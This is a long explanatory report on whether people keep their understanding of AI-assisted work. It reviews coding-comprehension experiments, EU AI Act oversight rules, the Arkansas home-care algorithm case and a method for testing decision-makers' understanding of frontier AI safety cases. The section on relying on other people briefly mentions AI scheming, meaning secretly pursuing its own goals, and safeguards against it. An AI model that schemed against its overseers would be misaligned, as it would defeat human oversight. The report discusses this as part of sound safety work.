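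Each task involved a single short piece of code, and the experiment did not include coding agents. The chatbot was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model that ran on the researchers' own hardware with its reasoning mode switched off. Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model could affect understanding in either direction. People would have less to correct and might learn less, but the code might also be closer to what they expected.

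### Learning a new tool with AI help

People can also lose the chance to learn a skill they would use on later projects. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 mostly junior software engineers, who had to use a library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the rest worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

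According to a summary of the study published by the AI company Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the control group 67 percent (p = 0.01). The gap is 17 percentage points, which makes the AI group's score about a quarter lower than the control group's, not 17 percent lower as the summary states. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

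These engineers knew a quiz was coming, unlike the participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment, but the researchers also encouraged them to work as fast as possible. Knowing about a test may therefore not protect learning when people are in a hurry.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

| How people used the AI | People | Quiz score | Time on the task |
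|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

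The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the control group, and the other 12 averaged about 33 percent (calculated from the table). This suggests that delegating work to the assistant lowered scores, while asking it questions did not. However, people chose how to use the assistant. Engineers who ask about concepts may be more curious or more able, and might have scored higher than the others even without AI.

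### When an agent edits the code

*(Im)Paired Programming* tested a more complete form of delegation. Its 54 computing students built a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half had a coding agent that edited their files directly, and the other half had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, which they had to adapt. No group worked without AI. Afterwards, everyone answered 12 questions about their own code.

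Students who used the agent built better websites in less time than those who used the chatbot, but understood them much less well. Their comprehension scores were more than 0.8 standard deviations lower (p < 0.002), which would put the average agent user below roughly four in five chatbot users if the scores follow a bell curve. They scored lower on every kind of question except one of the four, which asked how the website would behave if someone changed a given piece of code. Programmers who maintain a system often have to answer this kind of question, so the practical loss may be smaller than the overall score suggests.

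To find out, *(Im)Paired Programming* also had the students add features to their websites with only the limited chatbot to help. The agent group started from better code but did not end up much further ahead. Among students whose first websites were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

With the agent, beginners built first websites as good as those of more skilled students, but the beginners understood theirs less well. A manager who judged programmers by their finished work could no longer tell the two groups apart. The same would happen at the rent-support office if caseworkers copied an AI system's reasons into their decisions, because a well-argued refusal would not show that the caseworker knew the rules.

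### An average that hides large differences

Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, used a larger system than the other experiments, an online shop with about 250 files. The 21 students first had to add user registration to the site. Eleven, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and the other ten could use only the web. All 21 then had to add a login function without outside help. After each task, they sketched how the parts of the system fit together and answered multiple-choice questions.

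On a scale from 0 to 1, comprehension averaged 0.59 with AI and 0.62 without it. With so few people, the true average with AI could be anywhere from about 0.25 lower to 0.20 higher than without it (calculated from the published averages and spreads), so the result is compatible with a large loss, no loss or a gain.

The researchers then divided the students into three groups by how they approached the work.

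- Eight "AI-steered" students could not reliably understand the system or plan the change without AI. They averaged 0.36. Four of the five who had ChatGPT finished the registration task, but none of the eight finished the login task.
- Ten "understanding-gated" students made their own plan and checked code before they accepted it, but often needed AI to carry the plan out. They averaged 0.76, though only three of them finished the registration task.
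- Three "self-sufficient" students could do everything themselves. They averaged 0.73 and finished both tasks.

Later papers describe this study differently. Oertel and colleagues report that AI made no major difference to comprehension, then mention the low scores of the AI-steered group. Tavantzis and colleagues mention only that group, and cite its low scores to support the concern that productivity can grow faster than understanding.

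The original study supports that concern less strongly than it seems to. Alakmeh and colleagues formed the groups after the tasks, partly from the students' sketches and quiz answers, so the groups were bound to differ in comprehension. Three of the eight AI-steered students had no access to AI during the registration task, so using AI on that task can't explain their low scores. They may have relied on AI so much in the past that they never learned to work without it, or they may have been weaker programmers who would have struggled anyway.

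### Whether people can delegate and still understand

Defenders of AI assistance can reply that it also explains unfamiliar systems. Few newcomers to the rent-support office have a colleague who will answer questions about its program all day. In the experiment with the new library, engineers who asked for explanations did about as well as those who worked by hand, which fits this reply. The website experiment fits it less well, since the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 63.5 percent on the comprehension questions, the lowest score for any way of prompting. They may have asked because they were already confused.

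Research on education is just as mixed. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) reports a meta-analysis of studies in science and technology subjects that found a positive average effect of generative AI on learning. After a correction for publication bias, journals' tendency to favour positive results, the evidence favoured no overall effect. Results also varied so widely that a new study could plausibly find harm, no effect or a benefit. An average across such different uses of AI is weak evidence about any one of them, such as a tutor that gives hints or an agent that does the whole job.

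Checking what the AI produces may help people keep their understanding. In an experiment by Qiao and colleagues with 15 participants, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot improved performance on an existing program but not comprehension of it. Participants who often stopped to verify the code understood it better, though Oertel and colleagues' summary of the experiment gives no scores. In the website experiment, students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 77.7 percent, compared with 61.5 percent for those who accepted edits by just sending the next prompt. The file-by-file group had also done better on a web programming test beforehand (71 against 60 percent), which probably explains some of the gap. They still averaged less than the chatbot group, who had written most of their own code.

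Checking also takes time. In the library experiment, people who used AI in ways associated with high quiz scores took 22 to 24 minutes, compared with about 25 for people who worked without it. Only those who had the AI write everything saved much more time, and they averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Employers may have to choose between saving a lot of time and preserving staff understanding, at least while staff are learning something new.

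Teams have always relied on code they did not fully understand, such as libraries that strangers wrote and solutions copied from the web. Tavantzis and colleagues accept this, but argue that generative AI has changed its scale and speed. When a widely used library fails, its maintainers can often explain why, whereas nobody may ever have understood the code that an agent wrote for one office. The experiments tested individuals on their own code, so they can't show how often a whole team lacks this knowledge.

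Some developers would rather replace code than understand it. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed another 80. They found that agents were adding code faster than developers could understand and review it. One response, which they call "regenerative software", is to keep the specifications and tests and have AI rebuild the program from them when necessary. Staff would then have to understand the specification, which is shorter than the code. But no specification mentioned the interaction between a blank field and the AI model that delayed the claim of the woman from the shelter, so a rebuilt program would probably delay it again.

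### What practitioners recommend

Tavantzis and colleagues collected remedies from 76 sources published between February 2025 and September 2026, mostly articles by software professionals. Many were responses to a blog post by Storey, so similar advice in several articles may not reflect independent experience. The review describes what practitioners do or propose but does not test whether these remedies work.

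A common proposal is a *comprehension gate*, a check that someone understands a change before the team accepts it. The programmer might have to explain how the change works, how it could fail and why the team chose this solution. One source describes an AI agent that quizzes the programmer and blocks the change until she can explain it. This may help, since people in the memory experiments who knew a test was coming lost little by offloading. But a programmer in a hurry could get her answers from a second chatbot, so a colleague who asks questions face to face is probably harder to fool.

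Other advice is to limit each change to what one person can review in a sitting, and to record why the team made it. Several sources suggest working out a solution before consulting the AI. Doing so seemed to help some people correct the model's mistakes in the apartment-price experiments. Some practitioners keep AI away from code where mistakes are especially harmful, such as code that handles payments or deletes data.

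One source recommends an audit every three months to find debt that already exists. The team picks the files that change most often, checks which of them AI wrote, and tests whether two engineers can explain each one. Others watch for longer repair times after a failure, or for a rising share of changes that cause failures. These figures are easy to collect but can rise for other reasons, such as a staff shortage.

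When a team finds a gap in its understanding, practitioners suggest closing it with walkthroughs, pair work and regular rotation of reviewers. Some have programmers retype and discuss complicated AI-written code together. Others ask AI to explain the code, though according to one source, its explanation can't replace the team's own decision about what it believes.

Tavantzis and colleagues advise organisations not to use comprehension scores to judge individuals. They recommend measuring the team instead and using the result only to decide what knowledge to share. Teams already work under pressure to produce visible results, and a programmer who expects a low score to hurt her career has good reason to hide what she doesn't know. Measuring the team makes sense for an audit, whose purpose is to find gaps, but a team average can't show whether the person on duty can stop a faulty payment run.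 An office that needs to know this could set a separate qualifying test for that duty and keep the audit anonymous.

### How far the findings apply outside programming

Trials in other fields suggest that the effect of AI depends on which part of the work people hand over. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about 1,000 secondary school mathematics students. Those with access to a tutor based on GPT-4 did 48 percent better on practice problems, but 17 percent worse than the control group on a later exam without AI. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. The mathematics students could get the AI to do the exercises for them, whereas the people in the empathy trial did the exercises themselves with coaching from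 the AI.

An office could apply this distinction to its own staff. Caseworkers lose practice at drafting decisions when an AI system drafts every one, but they keep that practice and get feedback when the system comments on their own drafts. The second arrangement saves less time. Caseworkers may also pick up the AI's mistakes from its comments, so the office would have to check the comments.

Neither trial involved people who decide cases, and casework differs from programming in ways that could make the loss larger or smaller. A faulty program often crashes or fails a test, so the programmer learns that she misunderstood something. A caseworker who approves a wrong refusal may hear nothing unless the claimant appeals, and can go on misunderstanding the rule for years. But she also applies the same few rules to hundreds of claims, while the trial participants had only one session. She may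 learn the rules from reading so many drafts, though she may also stop reading them.

Staff experience also matters. The engineers in the library experiment were mostly junior, and the website and online-shop experiments used students. A caseworker who decided claims by hand for ten years before the AI was introduced already understands the rules and may retain that understanding for some time, but her successor might never develop it.

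Suppose the office has 40 caseworkers who score 80 percent on an unaided test. It then introduces AI drafts, and each year 15 percent of its caseworkers leave. Their replacements, who have only ever approved drafts, score 60 percent. After five years, about 18 of the original 40 are left, and the office's average has fallen to 69 percent even though nobody has forgotten anything. If the office had tested its staff only in the first few months, it would have found almost no change.

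## What the law requires and how officials can be tested

An institution can comply with the law even when its staff no longer understand how it works. Most legal duties in this area cover what information the institution must provide, and some cover what it must enable its staff to do, but few require it to check whether anyone understood.

An inspector at the rent-support office would check different things under each kind of duty. If the office has to supply information, she checks that the documents exist. If it has to enable people to understand, she also checks the training, the time allowed per claim and the screen on which caseworkers see the AI score. If it has to show that people understood, she asks for the results of a comprehension test. The office could pass the checks on documents and training even if half its caseworkers misread the score.

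### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems. Annex III, which lists many of them, includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. If the rent-support office were in the EU, the scoring model would probably be high-risk. The vendor would be the *provider* and the office the *deployer*.

Article 13 mainly requires providers to supply information. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, the provider's instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and "comprehensible to deployers". They must state the system's accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could affect it and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The vendor might have to tell the office that the model does badly on people who have just left a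 shelter. But the instructions are meant for the office's staff rather than its claimants, and the vendor would not have to test them on any caseworkers.

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, override it and stop it. Because this is a duty to enable understanding, a good manual, a clear screen and a stop button could satisfy much of it even if a particular caseworker learned nothing.

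*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes effective oversight as including "ensuring" that overseers properly understand the system, which is stronger than the article's word "enabled". The paper also notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific requirements for human involvement in AI-driven decisions.

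Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no test of competence. The strictest rule in Article 14 also sets no such test. It requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match by a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it.

A broader duty to train staff has become weaker. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough *AI literacy*, the skills and knowledge to make informed decisions about AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. Its preamble cites the burden of the old duty, particularly on smaller enterprises. An office could now comply by offering a course, even if staff learn little from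 it.

The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied from August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, give the new dates for Annex III. The dates for older systems come from the amending regulation.

| System | When Articles 13 and 14 apply |
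|---|---|
| New system on the Annex III list, such as the scoring model | From 2 December 2027 |
| New AI system covered through the product safety laws in Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| System that a public authority already uses when the rules start | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| Other system already in use when the rules start | Only if its design changes significantly |

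If the rent-support office bought its model before December 2027 and the vendor made no significant design changes, Article 14 might not protect its caseworkers until August 2030. It may be unclear whether retraining the model counts as a significant change.

Standards and official guidelines could still add a comprehension test. The standards are late, according to the amending regulation, which also provides for Commission guidelines on how to apply the requirements for high-risk systems. These guidelines could, for example, recommend that providers test their instructions on people similar to the intended overseers. Without such a test, an inspector would probably have to infer understanding from certificates of attendance.

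### What a claimant can demand

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives claimants a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a system listed in Annex III, apart from those for critical infrastructure, and has legal or similarly significant effects. The claimant must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other EU or national law can provide exceptions.

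Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, an unofficial copy of the amended text, gives 2 August 2026 as the general application date and does not list the right in Article 86 among the postponed provisions. But the rules that define high-risk systems are postponed. When the amendments were still a proposal, the Commission explained in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025) that provisions such as Article 86 might formally apply but would have no practical effect until some systems counted as high-risk. A claimant is therefore unlikely to benefit from Article 86 before December 2027.

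Whether an explanation is "meaningful" depends on what the claimant needs it for. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. "The system helped assess your claim" would not meet that standard. According to an analysis published by AlgoSoc, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical impact because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already contains an equivalent right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

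The EU's Court of Justice clarified the GDPR right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract because of an automated credit check, and the customer wanted to know how the check worked. The court ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula does not qualify, nor does a description of every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

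The suggestion matches the counterfactual question in a comprehension test. For example, a letter from the rent-support office could explain that the claim would have gone straight to payment if the address field had been filled in. But the ruling concerns the quality of the explanation and does not require anyone to check that claimants can use it.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) comes closer to requiring evidence of understanding. Since July 2023, its rules have required banks, insurers and other financial firms to communicate in a way that retail customers are likely to understand and that equips them to make informed decisions. Firms must test communications before sending them where appropriate, and must monitor the effects afterwards. Testing is more likely to be appropriate when a message prompts an important decision or when a misunderstanding could do serious harm.

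The FCA does not prescribe one test or a pass mark, so the rule's value depends on what firms measure. A bank might try two versions of a letter on customers and choose the one that gets more of them to click "accept", although the other may have made more of them aware of the fee. The bank could find this out by asking each group what the fee is. The rules do not cover benefit offices, but the same duty would suit their refusal letters, because recipients must decide whether to appeal.

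### Home care in Arkansas

In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm that its officials didn't understand to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities would receive. Nurses had previously set the hours using their own judgement. Under the new system, a nurse filled in a long questionnaire, and software sorted each person into a group with a set number of hours.

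Many people lost hours although their health had not improved. When they asked why, the nurses said the computer had decided. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented some of them, sued the department. The lawsuit revealed that the software vendor had implemented the algorithm incorrectly, so it did not properly account for cerebral palsy. There was also a problem with diabetes. The cerebral palsy error alone affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours.

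In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from applying the system to the people who had sued. The following year a lower court blocked the system permanently because the department had not given the public proper notice when it adopted the rule. The courts treated the case largely as a procedural failure. The department would have been in a much stronger legal position if it had properly published the same faulty algorithm and invited comments on it.

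A small prediction test might have found the error earlier. An official could have invented two people who differed only in that one had cerebral palsy, predicted which would get more hours, and run both through the software. If the software gave both the same hours, someone would have had to find out whether the official had misunderstood the algorithm or the software was wrong. Scoring predictions only against the software's output would have hidden the error, because an official who expected the right result would have been marked wrong. The test also needs a second answer key, based on what the rules are meant to do.

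### The Personal Understanding Statement

The most detailed proposal for testing an official's understanding comes from AI safety. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) is about people who decide whether to train or deploy the most capable AI systems. They often rely on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Time pressure and AI-written documents have weakened that evidence, because a document can now look coherent without anyone having understood its subject.

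The method starts with a file called the *Understanding Basis*, which domain experts prepare. It contains the safety case and four further checks:

- The argument has to hang together and withstand attempts to refute it.
- Its claims have to rest on evidence whose origin someone can trace.
- Its simplifications have to be close enough to the truth for the decision. Barrett and colleagues take their term for these, *felicitous falsehoods*, from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.
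- It has to agree with outside knowledge, or explain why it differs.

A simplified account of the rent-support office might assume that reviewers catch every error in the claims they see. This could be accurate enough for estimating staff costs, but not for estimating how many tenants go without money they are owed.

The decision-maker then writes a *Personal Understanding Statement*. Her main claim in it is that she understands enough to make this decision on the basis of the file. She has to support this claim for four objects. Suppose the director of the rent-support office is deciding whether to renew the AI score contract for another year.

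| Object | What the director has to understand |
|---|---|
| Choice of frame | Why the question is whether to renew the score, when the office could also choose claims for review in other ways |
| Decision | What renewal is for, and who bears the cost if she is wrong |
| System in context | How the form, program, model, reviewers and claimants affect one another |
| Safety justification | The argument and evidence that the office will not wrongly delay or refuse too many claims |

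She shows her grasp of each of the four objects through five abilities, which gives twenty combinations. She can *explain* the object in her own words, *reason* from the evidence to the conclusion, *predict* what would follow from a change, *challenge* the account by finding its weak points, and *revise* it by working out what would have to change if new evidence came in.

A director must choose the right frame to pass. She could understand the contract, the office and the safety argument perfectly and still fail if she chose the wrong one, because she would have answered the wrong question.

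### Three of the twenty combinations

To test *predict* for the system in context, an examiner could give the director a change she has not seen before. The office handles 10,000 claims a year, of which 8 percent score 70 or above, and its reviewers can deal with 80 claims a month. The vendor then updates the model, and the share rises to 12 percent. The examiner asks the director what will happen over the next six months.

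A passing answer would be that reviews rise from about 67 to 100 a month, 20 more than the reviewers can handle. After six months, 120 claims are waiting, so a newly flagged claim waits about six weeks before anyone opens it. She should also ask whose claims the extra ones are, since the update may have changed how the model treats blank fields. "Reviewers will be busier" would not pass, because she could not use it to decide whether to delay the update or hire someone.

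To test *challenge* on the safety justification, the examiner could plant an error in a one-page summary: "No household is refused without a human check, because reviewers examine every claim that the model considers risky." The second half of that sentence is true, but claims scoring below 70 go straight to payment or refusal, so the program can refuse a household without a human check. To pass, the director would have to point this out and ask for a check on a sample of those refusals. A director who had memorised the threshold might still miss the error, because she also has to notice what it implies for households whose claims score below it.

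The question for *revise* and the choice of frame could be "What finding would convince you that you are deciding the wrong thing?" The official could pass by saying she would have reviewers examine some randomly chosen claims alongside the flagged ones. If the random claims contained errors almost as often, she would stop asking whether to renew the score and ask how the office should choose claims for review. "If the vendor doubled its price" would be a weaker answer, because it could change her decision about the contract but not the question she was trying to answer.

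Barrett and colleagues give examples of pass criteria for such tests. In one test, the decision-maker predicts the effects of six hidden changes and must get at least five right or give good reasons for her answers. In another, someone who knows the case plants errors in a plausible analysis and does not tell her how many there are. She passes only if she finds and explains all of them, although well-argued false alarms do not count against her. Several of the tests rule out notes or AI assistance.

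### Recording what the decision-maker doesn't grasp

The statement includes a register of gaps. For each one, the decision-maker records how well she grasps the matter and whether her decision depends on it. The director's register might look like this:

| Matter | Her grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How 500 decision trees produce a score | Its role only | No, only on how well the scores work | Records the gap and moves on |
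| How the model treats blank fields | Partial | Yes | Has staff submit 200 old claims with and without the blanks before she decides |
| Whether the payment program follows the rules | Its role only | Yes | Relies on the programmer's tests and writes down why |
| How many automatic refusals are wrong | None | Yes | Does not renew until reviewers have checked a sample |

The second judgement makes the register useful. Without it, the list of what the director doesn't know would be endless, and an auditor could not tell harmless ignorance from negligence. If her decision depends on something she doesn't know, Barrett and colleagues allow her to find it out, rely on someone else and state why, or decline to decide.

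She also records any unease about the file, which should prompt a search for awkward facts that someone has left out. If she is still uneasy after the search, her unease becomes a formal objection to the case. One participant in the trial of the method was wary of a safety argument because it seemed complete, and observed that a well-built argument can make people feel they understand before they do. One reason to take that warning seriously is that FairAware users' confidence was a poor guide to their scores.

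The final verdict on her understanding can be "sufficient", "sufficient subject to reservations" or "insufficient". The completed statement stays on file, so an outsider can later see what she claimed to know when she decided.

### What the trial showed

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots share workspaces with people. Its chief executive wants to use an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write product code. A team of four played the experts and the decision-maker over 12 weeks, with support from a research leader and the method's developer.

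The exercise changed the decision. The team could not make a convincing case for deploying the agent as first planned, so they limited its use to product development and added controls. They then had to decide whether to invest in developing those controls further. Writing the statements also made team members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had built the file themselves. For example, the target in the safety case was to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000. One participant recorded having no understanding of where this figure came from, and noted that the decision depended on it. According to the team's list of objections to the case, nobody had derived the figure, so the gap was in the safety case as well as in the participant's knowledge.

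This is some evidence that preparing the statement is worthwhile, but not that the tests measure understanding. The team devised 33 tests but, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, took none of them. No real decision-maker has taken them either. Each member worked on only one of the four objects, so nobody produced a complete statement.

The paper also slightly overstates its coverage when it reports tests for all five abilities and all four objects. Its appendix lists the test for revising the safety justification as not yet developed, so only 19 of the 20 combinations have a test. Some of the scoring also looks weak, because decision-makers would mark five of the tests themselves. One of these tests covers how they would react on learning that the experts they relied on hadn't understood a risk either, and an official who wants a project to go ahead is a poor judge of their own answer.

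To validate the tests properly, researchers could give them to, say, 60 officials and then have the same officials judge new proposals, some with known flaws. If high scorers did not reject more of the flawed proposals, or rejected just as many of the sound ones, the tests would be measuring something else, such as fluency in meetings. Until someone does this, an institution can use the tests to find gaps but has little basis for using them to certify officials.

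### Relying on other people

No director can master all of the model, the payment program, housing law and audit statistics. Requiring officials to understand everything they approve would stop most decisions or teach officials to pretend that they do. Barrett and colleagues distinguish *direct grasp*, in which a person can reconstruct and defend part of a case herself, from *warranted deference*, in which she cannot do this but knows what role that part plays and has defensible grounds to trust the people who can. She has to state those grounds so that readers can tell what she understands from what she takes on trust.

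An expert's claim is good grounds for a decision only if it applies to that decision. RobotCorp hoped to rely on a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its AI could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing its own goals. But the case covered use inside Google and depended on Google's own oversight, which customers don't receive with the model. Reviewers also took "severe harm" to mean harm above $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The case had unresolved weaknesses too, but fixing them would not have shown that the model was safe enough for RobotCorp's use.

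A vendor might similarly show the director a favourable report on how its model performed in another city. If claimants there never leave the address field blank, the report is little help in predicting how the model would handle a claim from the woman from the shelter. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers state the conditions under which their safety claims hold and what customers must do to meet them, as suppliers of safety-critical parts already do in other industries.

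The expert also needs a way to check their judgment. A programmer who tests payment calculations can compare the results with the rules, as other programmers have done for decades. One of RobotCorp's proposed controls had no precedent, so the team concluded that deferring to experts could not settle how well it would work. The office would have to run a trial, however senior its experts were.

Getting several opinions helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose two checks each miss 10 percent of wrong refusals. If their misses are unrelated, only 1 percent get past both. But if both checkers rely on the vendor's incomplete list of exemptions, they miss the same cases, and the second check adds nothing. A director who doesn't understand either check can still ask where each one gets its data. She should also ask this when the vendor's AI helped write the report, because she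 may be relying on a system for evidence about itself.

#### What an audit can support

An auditor examines a random sample of 100 of the 9,200 claims that scored below 70 last year and finds no wrong decisions. The true error rate could still be almost 3 percent (the upper limit of a 95 percent interval), or about 270 claims. If people from shelters filed 2 percent of these claims, the sample would contain about two of theirs, far too few to show how the office treats that group.

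The director needs to know how many claims the auditor checked, how the auditor chose them, which groups were too small to judge and what has changed since the audit, even if she can't calculate the limit herself. An audit from before the last model update may describe a system that the office no longer uses. If she can't answer these questions, she is trusting the audit without knowing what it shows about the current system.

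#### What a proof can support

*Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that a program meets a precise specification. For the payment program, engineers might prove that it never pays more than $400 a month and always averages three months of income. The proof would cover every possible claim, including combinations that nobody thought of testing. It is probably the strongest reason for deference that the office could get, and the director would not need to understand the proof itself.

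She does have to understand, in plain language, what the specification includes and what it leaves out. If it omits the shelter exemption, engineers can prove that the program follows the specification while the office refuses people who qualify. The proof also assumes that the form passes on the right data. It would cover the AI score only if someone could state precisely which claims deserve a review, and in that case the office might not need the model.

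#### What the official keeps

Whoever she relies on, the director has to know what each assurance claims, what it assumes, and what would happen to claimants if it were wrong. She also has to know how to recognize that it has failed, for example from a rise in successful appeals. She can learn this without becoming a programmer, but she also needs the authority to stop the process. An examiner can test her by saying that one assurance no longer holds, for instance because the payment tests used last year's income limit, and asking which decisions she would suspend.

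Long chains of deference make this harder. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who defers to a chief technology officer, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. They leave open how the chief executive could show that this reliance is justified. At a minimum, she should be able to name the person at the end of the chain who examined the system directly, because otherwise everyone in the chain may believe that someone else did.

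A safeguard that works regardless of why a system fails can reduce how much people need to understand. RobotCorp's plan included physical protections on the robots, which would limit the harm from bad code whether the AI had made a mistake or was scheming. The rent-support office could pay provisional support to any household whose claim has waited more than two weeks. The director would still need to know that the payments go out on time and what they cost, but she would not need to foresee every reason the model might delay a claim.

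Sometimes the register will show that nobody understands a matter on which the decision depends. Barrett and colleagues argue that recognising this can itself be useful, especially for highly advanced AI, whose inner workings even its developers cannot fully inspect. The director then has nobody to defer to, but she may still be able to make a smaller decision. She could extend the contract for three months, have reviewers check every refusal during that time, and decide on the full year after seeing what they find.

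## Tracking understanding over time and isolating the effect of AI

If caseworkers at the rent-support office average 61 percent on a comprehension test, that score alone doesn't show whether their understanding has declined. They might have scored 75 percent two years earlier, or 50. The office has to test more than once to detect a decline, and to attribute it to AI, the office also has to estimate how caseworkers would have scored without AI.

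### Making repeated tests comparable

Large surveys keep some questions each time and replace the rest. Giving the same questions every time would be simplest, but staff would pass them on to each other and some would go out of date. If the office replaced every question, it couldn't tell whether a change in the average came from the people or from the test.

The Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) tests adults in about 30 countries. OECD's *Relationship of the Survey of Adult Skills to other international adult skills* reports that 28 of the 80 literacy questions and 32 of the 80 numeracy questions in the survey's second cycle had appeared in the first. These shared questions link the two cycles.

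The office could do the same with a test of 20 questions, eight of them shared. Suppose the overall average rises from 70 percent in 2026 to 72 percent in 2028, while the average on the shared questions falls from 70 to 62 percent. The 12 new questions must have averaged about 79 percent. They were probably easier, and understanding has probably declined by about eight points. Because the same people answered both sets in 2028, the office can also measure how much easier the new questions are and use some of them to link to the next test.

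With only eight shared questions linking the results, a change in one can distort the comparison. If a newspaper story about the shelter exemption raised the score on one question from 60 to 100 percent, the shared average would rise by five percentage points. The office should check whether scores on the shared questions changed by similar amounts and look into any that didn't.

Updating questions to keep them relevant can make results impossible to compare over time. The OECD replaced its test of problem solving in "technology-rich environments" with one of adaptive problem solving, and the two sets of results are not comparable. The definition of success can also change. Older surveys matched each score with tasks that a person at that level would complete 80 percent of the time, and the OECD lowered this to 67 percent. The change did not affect people's scores, but the same score now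 corresponded to harder tasks. An office that changed its definition of "understands the AI score" in this way would report more staff who understand it, even if their understanding had not improved.

### When the right answers change

Literacy surveys can reuse a question because its answer stays the same, but answers about the rent-support office can change with its rules. A couple with an average income of $2,450 doesn't qualify when the limit is $2,400 but does after the city raises it to $2,600, so a caseworker who relies on the old answer will then be wrong.

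The shared questions should therefore test abilities, such as predicting what will happen to a claim or finding a planted error. The office should update the answer key before each round. To do so, it would run the test claims through the current program and model, and have someone check the payments by hand against the current rules, in case the program contains a mistake like the one in Arkansas.

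Updating the key can change how hard a question is. The $2,450 claim was $50 over the old limit but is $150 under the new one. To keep the difficulty similar, the office could use a claim $50 over the limit in both years. For the AI score, it could include the same number of claims that score between 60 and 80 each year, since prediction is hardest in that range.

However, the office shouldn't make the questions easier just because the system has become more complicated. If the city adds six exemptions and caseworkers now get more claims wrong, the lower score correctly shows that the system is harder to understand.

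### Comparing offices that adopt AI with offices that don't

Between two rounds of testing, experienced staff may leave, the legislature may pass new laws and the system may become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI. A comparison with similar offices can account for the changes that affect all of them equally.

Suppose a state has 20 rent-support offices. Ten adopt an AI system that drafts decisions, and ten don't.

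| Offices | Score before | Score a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted AI | 70 | 61 | −9 |
| Did not adopt AI | 69 | 66 | −3 |
| Difference | | | −6 |

Scores fell by 9 points in the offices that adopted AI and by 3 points in those that didn't, so the fall associated with AI is 6 points. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that without AI both would have changed by the same amount, which is called the *parallel trends* assumption. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) explains that nobody can test this assumption directly, because nobody can observe how the adopting offices would have scored without AI.

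Earlier test rounds can make the assumption more or less plausible. For example, the adopting offices might have scored 76, 73 and 70 in the three rounds before adoption, while the others stayed at 69. The adopting offices would then already have been losing three points a round more than the others. If that difference had continued, they would have lost six points without AI, and the estimated effect would shrink from six points to three. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020), a guide to judging such studies, notes that this check is impossible with only one measurement before the change and one after, and that earlier trends may reveal little if scores were already near the highest or lowest possible.

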